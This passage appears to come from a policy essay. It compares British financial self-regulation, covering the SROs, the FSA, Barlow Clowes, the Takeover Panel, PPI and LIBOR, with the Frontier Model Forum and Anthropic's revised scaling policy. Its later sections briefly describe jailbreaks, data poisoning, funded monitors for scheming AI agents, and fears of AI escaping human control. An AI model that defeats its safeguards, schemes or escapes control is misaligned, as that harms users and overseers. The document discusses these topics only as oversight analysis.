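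Five of the nine bodies merged into the FSA were public authorities. The government could have left those five alone if it had only wanted to end self-regulation, so overlap between regulators clearly influenced the FSA's design.

It does not explain why the SROs had to become part of a statutory body. Ministers could have merged them into one large SRO, or created the two regulators Taylor proposed. Other countries also had several regulators. In November 1997 the Treasury minister Alistair Darling said that Sweden was the only member of the European Union or the G8 with a single one (Hansard, 1997).

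There is little evidence on cost. Brown complained that firms' compliance departments were now almost bigger than their marketing departments, but his statement contained no estimate of savings. Halstead reported that the merged regulator was expected to cut the combined budget by at least 20 per cent. That would have lowered firms' fees, but fees are only part of what regulation costs a firm. In the Bank of England's *Reforms to the UK monetary policy framework and financial services regulation* (1997), the Governor doubted that structure mattered most and argued that success depends on how people manage regulation within whatever structure they have.

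### The Bank of England's independence

The decision on interest rates forced the government to think about whether the central bank should also supervise banks. Taylor considers the arguments finely balanced. A central bank that supervises banks learns things that help it set interest rates. But it may hesitate to raise rates if this could make banks fail, and when a bank does fail, the public may also lose faith in its monetary policy. About half of the countries with independent central banks gave them both roles.

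Two circumstances specific to Britain decided the matter. First, Labour had a low opinion of the Bank as a supervisor, partly because of the collapse of Barings and the fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which closed in 1991. The Labour MP Giles Radice reminded Brown that a Commons committee with a Conservative majority had also seen a strong case for taking supervision away from the Bank. Second, the government needed a bill to make the Bank independent, and by adding a few clauses it could transfer supervision to SIB without creating a new agency in a crowded parliamentary session.

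This explains the date and scale of the reform well, but it explains the end of the SROs less well, because Labour had planned to absorb them before it decided anything about the Bank. If Labour had not made the Bank independent, it would probably still have abolished the SROs, perhaps later and without including the banks in the reform. A re-elected Conservative government would probably have kept them, since Clarke had said in 1995 that no fundamental change was needed. The change of government therefore seems to have contributed more to the end of the SROs than the Bank's independence did.

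### The older shift from clubs to statute

Some writers think self-regulation ended before 1997. Booth regards SIB as "quasi-governmental" from the start, since it answered to the Treasury and had some civil servants on its staff. Taylor says true self-regulation in the City ended about fifteen years before the 2000 Act. He thinks Labour kept calling the system self-regulatory partly so that it could blame each new failure on the Conservative government's choice in 1986.

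On this view, the reform removed a layer of private bodies from a system already based on statute. The FSA was also legally the same private company as SIB, still funded by fees from firms, so Labour never created the statutory commission it had demanded. But Booth and Taylor understate what the SROs still controlled. The SROs admitted and disciplined their own members, and practitioners sat on the boards that set their policies. The 2000 Act ended that and gave the FSA powers no SRO had held, such as the power to fine people outside the industry for manipulating markets.

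Taylor also describes a slower shift from informal authority to law. Before 1979 the Bank of England supervised the leading banks mostly through interviews and persuasion. It had legal power to direct them but never formally used it. This worked because the banks were few, knew one another and wanted the Bank's favours. Then riskier lenders outside this circle failed in the 1970s, and the Bank and the main banks had to commit £1.2 billion to a rescue. Foreign firms arrived in large numbers after 1979, and privatisation brought in new small shareholders. These newcomers had no reason to follow the City's unwritten rules, so governments gradually replaced those rules with law. Taylor draws partly on the political scientist Michael Moran, whose work on banking policy records that even the prime minister and Chancellor of the late 1970s doubted whether the Bank was suited to formal supervision.

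City firms' demand for a precisely worded rule book, which Black describes, was part of the same change. Once investors could sue, firms could no longer rely on the judgement of experienced colleagues to protect them.

In the Lords debate on Barings, Viscount Falkland, who had worked in the City, said that the "old-boy network" of fifteen years earlier would not have let such a bank disappear so readily. He thought that the new compliance officers concentrated on minor matters and missed "the bigger fish". Eatwell drew the opposite lesson, complaining that the word "informal" kept recurring in reports on the Bank's failures. Falkland was probably right that the old network would have tried harder to save Barings, but the same habits of trust had helped Barings get its concession.

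This long shift helps to explain why the City resisted so little in 1997. Prudential had already asked for something close to a statutory regulator in 1994, and in May 1997 the Labour MP Stuart Bell told the Commons that the City had accepted independent statutory regulation. But the shift did not make abolition inevitable. The United States had regulated securities by statute since the 1930s, yet its Securities and Exchange Commission still relied heavily on SROs.

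### Capture or incapacity

The government's later account, the *UK Case Study*, says the 1986 arrangements were still "susceptible to regulatory capture". In opposition, Labour had similarly argued that industry-dominated boards kept the SROs from enforcing their rules. Taylor reports this argument but says it can be disputed in several ways. The *UK Case Study* is also a government's defence of its own reform, and its description of the arrangements as susceptible to capture doesn't establish that capture occurred.

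A regulator that lacks the staff, skill or powers to do its job can look much like one that serves its members, because both let bad conduct continue. They need different remedies, since hiring more inspectors will do little to stop a regulator from serving its members, and a more independent board won't do much to help it understand what it is inspecting. Four questions help to tell the two apart.

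| Question | Answer that suggests capture | Answer that suggests incapacity | The British record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the regulator know about the problem? | It knew and did not act | It did not know | LAUTRO and SIB knew that buyers could not see advisers' commission, and defended this. IMRO did not discover the Maxwell thefts |
| Who gained from its mistakes? | Mainly its powerful members | No particular group | The commission agreement favoured established insurers. SIB's first rule book burdened almost every firm |
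| Did a regulator with less industry control do better? | Yes | No | Firms directly under SIB handled pension transfers as badly as SRO members |
| Did more staff and better methods help? | Hardly | Yes | After 1992 IMRO punished misconduct faster, but it still found Morgan Grenfell's problems late |

The comparison with SIB is the most useful evidence, but it is imperfect because SIB was also funded by industry fees and had practitioners on its board, so both tiers could have shared the same bias. The Bank of England's treatment of Barings suggests that a public authority could be just as trusting. SRO officers also gave poor marks to most of their own members' pension files, which one would not expect from staff protecting those members.

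The case for capture is strongest on commission, where the regulators kept rules that suited the insurers until ministers intervened. Incapacity is a better explanation for the poor monitoring of firms. In its published criticism, SIB mainly faulted IMRO for taking too much on trust, although SIB also wanted tighter rules on board members' private interests.

SIB's limited powers made both problems harder to correct. Taylor notes that the American commission could intervene in its SROs in ways that SIB could not. SIB's power to withdraw recognition was enough to replace FIMBRA and LAUTRO with the PIA, but not to make an SRO's inspectors ask better questions.

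The slow response to pension mis-selling is the hardest case to classify. LAUTRO's staff may have been too busy to see the danger before 1992, or the insurers on its board may not have wanted to lose the sales. If minutes or internal memos showed that the board had refused a warning proposed by staff, that would suggest capture. The published inquiries and parliamentary answers do not establish which explanation is correct.

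## Cases that do not fit the story of failed self-regulation

Four other British cases make it harder to conclude from the SROs' record that industry bodies fail and that the state should regulate instead. A government department licensed the fraudulent investment firm Barlow Clowes, and banks went on mis-selling payment protection insurance for years under the statutory FSA. The Takeover Panel, a body of practitioners, has policed company takeovers since 1968. The manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate that a bankers' association compiled, looks most like a plain failure of self-regulation, though public authorities missed warnings too.

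### Barlow Clowes

Barlow Clowes took money from small savers, many of them elderly, and promised to put it into gilts, which are British government bonds. When the firm collapsed in 1988, one of its liquidators said "there were no gilts". *DTI failed to police Clowes properly* (Willcock, 1995) reports that Peter Clowes, who ran the firm, had spent the money on yachts, houses, private jets and secret company deals. Investors claimed £191 million, and government inspectors traced about £100 million of misused money. A court jailed Clowes for ten years.

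The Department of Trade and Industry was responsible for licensing Barlow Clowes under the 1958 Act that Gower had found so inadequate. The minister Tony Newton gave the department's account in October 1988 (Hansard, 1988). The firm first approached officials in 1975–76, but they misunderstood the point at issue, and it carried on without a licence. When officials noticed the firm again in late 1983, they wrongly thought it was about to join NASDIM, a self-regulatory body and forerunner of FIMBRA, whose members did not need a government licence. The department could then either prosecute the firm or license it. It issued licences in October 1985, relying on an auditor's report and assurances from the firm's solicitors, and renewed them in 1986 and 1987.

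Tony Blair, speaking for Labour, read out the warnings the department had received. NASDIM had called the firm unsuitable for a licence. The Bank of England had objected in 1985, and one of its senior officials suspected fraud the next year. In 1987 the Stock Exchange reported "serious doubts" about whether the firm was fit and proper. Newton replied that most of this was rumour, not evidence, and that the department had no power to investigate a partnership or freeze its assets. He said that if it had refused a licence, the quickest investors would have withdrawn their money and left the rest with nothing.

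Ian Stewart, a Conservative MP, later answered the last point. He said that if the money was there, investors would not have lost by a closure, and if it was not, there was no case for a licence. Stewart had the stronger argument, because a licence also let the firm take in new money. But the old law was weak. SIB moved to close Barlow Clowes in May 1988, within weeks of the new system coming into force, and Newton said it did so by agreement because its powers were stronger. SIB's speed was therefore due as much to the 1986 Act as to any better judgement.

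The government at first refused to compensate anyone, but changed its mind after the ombudsman published his report, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration's *Barlow Clowes affair* (1989). He made five findings of maladministration, meaning faulty conduct by a department. According to Lord Ezra's summary of the report in the Lords (Hansard, 1989), better inquiries might have closed the firm at the end of 1985. The Trade Secretary, Nicholas Ridley, rejected the main findings and denied any legal liability, but still paid compensation "out of respect for the office" of the ombudsman.

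Hansard (1989) records that investors recovered 90 per cent of the first £50,000, 80 per cent of the next £50,000 and 60 per cent of anything above that. Ridley put the cost at £150 million and expected the liquidators to return more than £60 million of it. Someone with £120,000 in the firm would have received £97,000, about twice the £48,000 maximum under the industry's own compensation scheme. Someone with £50,000 would have received £45,000 from the government, slightly less than the £48,000 the industry scheme paid.

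The inspectors took six years to report and concluded in 1995 that the department had not shown "the characteristics of a competent regulatory authority". Like IMRO over Maxwell, it had trusted the firm's side and discounted outside warnings. The industry body had given the better advice. Unlike the Maxwell pensioners, the victims had an ombudsman who could take up their case.

### The Takeover Panel

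Hostile takeover bids, in which one company tries to buy enough shares to control another whose directors oppose the bid, became common in Britain in the 1950s. Directors sometimes fought them off without consulting their shareholders, for example by issuing new shares to a friendlier buyer. In 1959 the Bank of England persuaded the City to produce a code of conduct. Kershaw (2015), in *Corporate Law and Self-Regulation*, calls it wholly unsuccessful. The code had no body to enforce it, and some of its wording was vague, such as a requirement to give shareholders "adequate time (say three weeks)" to accept an offer.

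After more scandals in 1967, the Bank of England brought the City's trade associations together again. Four merchant bankers drafted most of a stricter Takeover Code, and in 1968 the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers began to administer it. The Code requires bidders to treat shareholders equally, forbids directors to frustrate a bid without shareholders' approval, and requires anyone who acquires 30 per cent of a company to offer to buy the rest. For almost four decades the Panel had no legal powers of its own, yet Kershaw finds that firms complied almost completely.

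He attributes much of this to the merchant banks. They were few, worked close together and appeared in one bid after another, so each expected to need the Panel's goodwill again. The Code also brought them fees. Under it, a cash bidder's financial adviser must confirm that the funds exist, and advisers charge for that work and for predicting how the Panel will rule. Because the same banks acted for bidders in one deal and targets in the next, they had little reason to push for rules that favoured either side.

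Speed mattered to both sides, since a company fighting a takeover bid finds it hard to do anything else. The Panel assigns an official to each bid and borrows some of its staff from City firms. *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?* (Armour and Skeel, 2006) compares the Panel with the Delaware courts, which handle most American takeover disputes. Those courts are quick by legal standards but often take weeks or months, whereas the Panel's staff needed only hours to consider a difficult point.

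Breaches were also easy to spot, because a takeover has at least two well-advised parties, and often a rival bidder, watching for one another's mistakes, and the financial press watches them all. People who bought personal pensions had nobody comparable watching the seller for them.

The Panel's sanctions start with a private reprimand, followed by public censure. The most severe is the "cold shoulder", a notice that City firms must not act for the offender in a takeover. The trade associations originally agreed to discipline members who ignored such a notice, and the FCA now requires the firms it regulates to obey it. By 2015 the Panel had used the cold shoulder only twice, in 1992 and 2010. Kershaw argues that penalties are rare because the Panel supervises each bid closely, though he admits that nobody has measured this. For most regulators, so few penalties would suggest weak enforcement.

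Writers disagree about who made the system work. Armour and Skeel give most credit to the pension funds and insurers that owned a growing share of British companies and wanted rules that protected shareholders. Kershaw replies, with strong evidence, that bankers wrote the Code, and adds that some big investors had profited from breaches of the earlier one. On either account, a small group with money and influence wanted the rules enforced, but no such group backed the customers of firms regulated by FIMBRA and LAUTRO.

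The banks' self-interest was not enough to start the Panel. Before 1968, every bank would have gained if all had followed the 1959 code, but each could win business by helping its client evade it. The Bank of England resolved this problem, while newspapers discussed a British version of the SEC as the alternative. Kershaw thinks the threat of legislation was fairly remote, because governments then expected the City to solve its own problems. He doubts that other countries could copy the arrangement, and points to Brazil, where the association of listed companies stayed out of a similar scheme.

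The Panel has been successful, but it is not neutral. After the American company Kraft took over Cadbury in 2010, critics asked whether British companies had become too easy to buy. The Panel consulted on its rules but did not seriously reconsider the ban on defensive tactics. Kershaw points out that this ban also keeps takeover disputes out of the courts, so the Panel has an institutional interest in preserving it.

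### The Panel in court

A body that can shut people out of a market without legal authority raises a problem of accountability, which the Court of Appeal addressed in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). In late 1986, Datafin and Norton Opax were competing to buy the printing firm McCorquodale. The Kuwait Investment Office, which had a financial interest in Norton Opax's success, bought McCorquodale shares at 12.2p above Norton Opax's cash price and then accepted Norton Opax's offer for them. Datafin complained that the Kuwait Investment Office and Norton Opax were secretly acting together. The Panel dismissed the complaint on 24 November, and Datafin went to court the next day.

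The Panel argued that judges had no jurisdiction because its power came from the consent of the market, not the state. It also warned that losing bidders would use lawsuits to cause delay. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, marvelled that the Panel did its work "without visible means of legal support", but asked what would happen if it went off the rails. The court held that it could review the Panel's decisions because the Panel was performing a public function, and the Stock Exchange and the Department of Trade and Industry stood ready to punish people who defied it.

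Datafin still lost, because the court found no fault in the Panel's decision. Donaldson added that judges should normally let a ruling stand during a bid and correct any error afterwards, to guide future cases. The judgment gave people a remedy against an abusive Panel and gave bidders little reason to sue for tactical advantage. It also shows that "self-regulation" was only partly accurate even in 1986, because although the Panel had no statutory basis, public authorities backed it and the courts could review its decisions.

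Parliament gave the Takeover Panel a statutory basis because a European directive required one. Interim regulations took effect on 20 May 2006, and the relevant part of the Companies Act replaced them on 6 April 2007. The Panel had resisted the idea since the 1980s. According to Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers*, it mainly feared that legal rules would bring legal challenges and reduce its speed and flexibility. It relented as negotiators added safeguards. In *PCP 2005/5* (2005), the Panel insisted on keeping control of its own organisation and procedures, and the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) confirm that it retained considerable autonomy.

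The Panel gained powers to demand information, order an offender to compensate shareholders and ask a court to enforce its rulings, according to Private Funds CFO's *powers of the panel*. It also gained immunity from damages, which the SROs had under the 1986 Act. It went on writing the Code and supervising bids much as before, and Mukwiri considers the change "hardly noticeable". Kershaw predicted in 2015 that the Panel would probably never use its new powers, but in 2017 it went to court to make the businessman Dave King bid for the company that owned Rangers football club. King had little need of the City's goodwill, and a club-like regulator finds such people the hardest to discipline.

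### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness, an accident or job loss. Lenders usually sold it with the loan, when customers were focused on borrowing. Some customers did not know they had bought it, and others could never have claimed because the policy excluded the self-employed or people with existing illnesses. With a "single-premium" policy, the lender added the whole price to the loan at the start and charged interest on it.

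As with personal pensions, sellers of payment protection insurance had a strong reason to ignore whether the product suited the buyer. Nobody told Susan Plevin, whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2014, that 71.8 per cent of the £5,780 she paid for her policy went in commission.

The FSA took over the regulation of general insurance sales in January 2005. Before then, as Booth notes, only consumer protection law covered them, although many sellers also belonged to a voluntary industry scheme. Lenders had therefore sold a large part of the 64 million PPI policies before the FSA regulated those sales. But the FSA knew of the problem within a year. The charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about PPI to the Office of Fair Trading in September 2005, and the FSA's own first review that autumn found poor selling.

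The FSA responded with warnings, further reviews and fines. The largest fine in those years was £7 million, imposed on the bank Alliance & Leicester in 2008. The FSA did not ask lenders to stop selling single-premium policies with unsecured loans until early 2009. In August 2010 it set out how firms must handle complaints about past sales. The British Bankers' Association challenged these rules in court and lost in April 2011, after which the banks began to pay compensation on a large scale.

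| | Personal pensions | PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator when the system or remit began | SIB and the SROs, April 1988 | FSA, January 2005 |
| Industry-wide rules on redress | October 1994 | August 2010 |
| Time taken | About six and a half years | About five and a half years |
| Total redress | £11.8 billion | £38.3 billion, from 2011 to 2019 |

PPI cost more than three times as much as the pensions review, or about twice as much after adjusting for inflation. The totals measure slightly different things, because PPI payments included refunds of high, undisclosed commission. PPI harmed each victim less, with redress averaging about £600 per policy sold, compared with about £10,500 per pension case with a loss.

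A statutory regulator with one rule book and no members to please was thus only a year quicker than the two-tier system. Booth cites a calculation by Andy Haldane of the Bank of England that Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011, so a general lack of staff does not obviously excuse the delay. The FSA was better placed than FIMBRA to impose a huge bill on the banks once it decided to, and it defended that decision in court, but it was hardly better at preventing the harm.

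### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what big banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and financial contracts with a face value of at least $300 trillion. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) had run it since 1986. Every morning, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow. The compilers threw out the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

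This method reduced the effect of a false estimate but did not eliminate it. Suppose that sixteen banks submit rates, so that the middle eight are averaged, and a bank whose honest figure is 3.00 per cent submits 2.90 instead. The compilers discard 2.90 as too low, but the average now includes a figure they would otherwise have discarded, say 2.96, in place of 3.00. The average falls by an eighth of 0.04, or 0.005 percentage points. A trader with £10 billion of contracts that gain when LIBOR falls would make an extra £125,000 over three months. Whoever held the other side would lose the same amount and have no way of noticing.

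Traders at several banks asked colleagues to skew their estimates for this reason. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks also submitted low figures because the market would have taken a high one as a sign that others thought them risky. In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million for both kinds of conduct, and larger settlements with other banks followed.

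The BBA was badly placed to stop any of this. It was the trade association of the banks that supplied the estimates and traded on the result. Journalists questioned the rate in 2008, and the BBA reviewed it that year but kept the basic method. It could remove a bank from the panel, but it had no statutory powers, and no public authority formally supervised how it ran the rate.

Public authorities had heard the warnings as well. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the Bank of England proposals for reform in June 2008. The FSA supervised the British panel banks, and its auditors later found that it had received signs of false estimates during the crisis and failed to follow them up. Submitting estimates for LIBOR was not a regulated activity, which made the subject easier to overlook. A similar gap between pension law and investment law had left it unclear who was responsible for the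 Maxwell funds.

The government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review the system. His report, *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR*, appeared in September 2012 and recommended reforming the rate instead of scrapping it. Its main proposals were to:

- make running LIBOR and submitting to it regulated activities, and make manipulation a crime;
- transfer the rate from the BBA to a new administrator, which an independent committee would choose;
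- require banks to support their estimates with records of real transactions;
- stop publishing rates for currencies and periods in which there was little lending;
- wait three months before revealing each bank's estimate, so that banks had less reason to disguise their weakness.

Parliament passed the necessary law that December. A private company took over from the BBA in early 2014, and banks still supplied the figures. This was closer to supervised self-regulation than to direct state control. The new arrangement could not fix the shortage of actual loans on which to base the estimates. Most LIBOR rates ended in December 2021, and markets moved to rates based on actual transactions.

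### What separated the Panel from the failures

| Case | Who was in charge | Who could see misconduct early | What honest conduct meant for the main firms | Sanction available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Clowes | A government department | Other regulators, but not investors | The end of the business | Refusing a licence, which officials were afraid to do |
| Takeover Panel | Practitioners, with a statutory basis from 2006 | Rival bidders, targets and the press | Fees and future business | Censure, then exclusion |
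| PPI | A statutory regulator from 2005 | Consumer groups, but few buyers | Less commission | Fines, and later redress |
| LIBOR | A trade association | Staff inside the banks | Smaller trading gains, or looking weaker than rivals | Removal from the panel |

The incentives to complain and to comply separate the successes from the failures in these cases better than legal status does. In takeovers, the people a breach would hurt could see it at once, could afford to object and could get a ruling while it still mattered. The firms that advised on the rules also earned more if everyone followed them. In the other three cases, the victims knew too little to complain in time, and the firms profited from the misconduct.

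The sanction also mattered, mainly in whether the regulator was willing to use it. The Panel could exclude one adviser or bidder without disrupting anyone else's business. The Department of Trade and Industry feared that refusing a licence would hurt the investors it was meant to protect. Similarly, SIB could not easily withdraw IMRO's recognition.

These four cases show very little about how often each kind of regulation works, because they were chosen for not fitting the story of failed self-regulation. The only success among them had visible conduct, expert parties, quick rulings and a credible threat all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of these it needed. Takeovers also differ from retail finance in ways that no choice of regulator would change, and a practitioner body might have handled PPI even worse than the FSA did.

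The Panel is the closest thing to an experiment, because it did much the same work before and after it gained a statutory basis in 2006. Its record suggests that a statutory basis need not ruin a practitioner body that already works. We cannot infer from it whether a statute would have rescued a failing body, and we would need evidence from other industries to go much further.

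## The Frontier Model Forum and voluntary safety commitments

The AI industry already has a body for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). It publishes guidance, funds research and lets its members privately warn one another about dangers, but it does not police them. The Forum's *Publications* page dates its launch to 26 July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

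### Who runs it

The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. *Our mission* sets out three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its membership rules define a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

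Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, as republished on the website Siviq. The return classes four of the five voting directors as independent, but on that form the word means roughly that the Forum itself did not pay them. All four worked for member companies, as did all six board members named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), most of them in policy or public affairs. At the launch, the founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

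Members' fees fund the Forum's work, and the sums are small. Revenue was $2 million in the first financial year and $3 million in the next. Those figures would fit an annual fee of $500,000 per member, with four members in the first year and six in the second, though the Forum does not state its rate. It spent just over $1 million in the first year, about a fifth of it on lawyers. The executive director, Chris Meserole, started in October 2023, and the first employee under him started in March 2024.

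The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures. But he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what antitrust law allows companies to tell each other. Both suggestions are sensible, but they would also suit the Forum's members.

### Guidance and grants

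By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Many propose common terms or methods for work that each company had been doing in its own way. A March 2025 brief covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It sorts the results into those companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves.

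In November 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December. The method could help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but does not require them to fix any.

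The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The Forum has given the fund's size as "over $10 million" and as $12 million.

| Round | Grants | Recipients | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4 million | 12 | Tests for biological risks and for deceptive behaviour by models |
| Second, late 2025 | More than $5.2 million | 11 | Apollo Research's monitors for scheming AI agents; FAR.AI's study of how models withstand attack |

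The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the second group of grantees came from more than 100 proposals. One product of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Developers, regulators and academics can use it, so it benefits far more than the Forum's members.

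The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over running the fund itself, so a body governed by AI companies now distributes money to researchers who study the dangers of those companies' products. There is no sign that this has influenced any grant, but an outside manager gave better protection against such influence.

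### What members tell one another

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a company's systems and take or alter a model;
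- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

If staff at one company find a jailbreak that defeats their model's safeguards, they can send it in confidence to the other five, which can test it on their own models and block it before attackers use it. The recipients may use it only for safety and security, for instance to improve their defences or tests. That restriction is the clearest rule on members' conduct that the Forum has published.

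The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had "successfully shared" such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It did not give the number of reports, name the companies that sent them or describe any danger anyone had averted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member shared everything it knew or only received warnings.

The Forum was founded to share information with governments too, but they are not yet part of the arrangement. In May 2026 the exchange was still a pilot among the six members, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum planned to extend it to other developers and to "explore" sharing with governments. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the American government. Officials can therefore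 learn of these dangers in other ways, but they depend on what each company chooses to tell them.

Some of the secrecy has good reasons behind it. A published jailbreak would help attackers, and companies will say less if admitting a problem could lead to a penalty. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing firmly separate from compulsory incident reports, with near misses generally shared voluntarily. This may well produce more honest warnings, but regulators would hear about many near misses only if the companies decided to tell them.

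### No power over members

The Forum's *Membership* page comes closest to a set of standards. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge their risks, disclose guidelines for managing them, and have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

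These are conditions for joining, and the Forum's published terms do not provide for later inspections, fines or expulsion. Its bylaws may let members remove one another, as many associations' bylaws do, but there is no public sign that they have ever done so. No title in its list of publications suggests criticism of a member. Since the members appoint the board, any public rebuke would come from a body that the rebuked company helps to run.

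The Forum would not have qualified as an SRO under Britain's 1986 Act, which required binding rules, and it has never presented itself as a regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Several large developers are outside the Forum, including five of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026): SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the French company Mistral, and China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades involve considerable judgement. Mistral told Axios, in *AI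 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls. It also objected to a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Even so, because the Forum requires members to have a record of safety work, it is unlikely to reach the developers that do the least of it.

Two older bodies do related work, also without regulatory powers. Partnership on AI brings companies together with academics, charities and media organisations to write voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, builds shared tests of computing speed and, more recently, of how often models give harmful answers.

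### Promises that companies write for themselves

The most specific commitments on frontier AI are in the companies' own safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company typically identifies the gravest risks and sets capability thresholds, such as a model being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It then tests its models against the thresholds and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. Every Forum member has published a framework. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

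Some American states now require large developers to publish a framework, but each developer still chooses most of what goes into it. The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the text. Companies have revised other promises too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed those bans by 2026.

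### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

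The policy affected what Anthropic built. To meet the third level, the company developed filters that check whether users are asking for, or the model is giving, help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using that level's safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separates the plans Anthropic will pursue whatever its competitors do from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic believes those recommendations would manage the risks adequately if every developer followed them.

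The new version also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress. It must also report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though none of its models required this when the policy took effect.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to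 provide the safeguards needed at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND study's conclusion that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The first reason is a real difficulty for any framework built on thresholds. The third is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because the promise was written for exactly the case in which safeguards were not ready. If they were impossible to build, the old policy would have required the company to stop. The argument depends mainly on the executive's point that a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. That could be true, but it was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic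 already had competitors.

### The critics' case

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions. Frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one version, though it may be reasonable when the technology changes so fast.

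The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* with a coalition. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

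Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners and an entrepreneur who campaigns for faster AI development under the online name Beff Jezos. Signatories who disagree so widely about AI are unlikely to share one motive, although a few, such as a co-founder of xAI, have ties to competitors.

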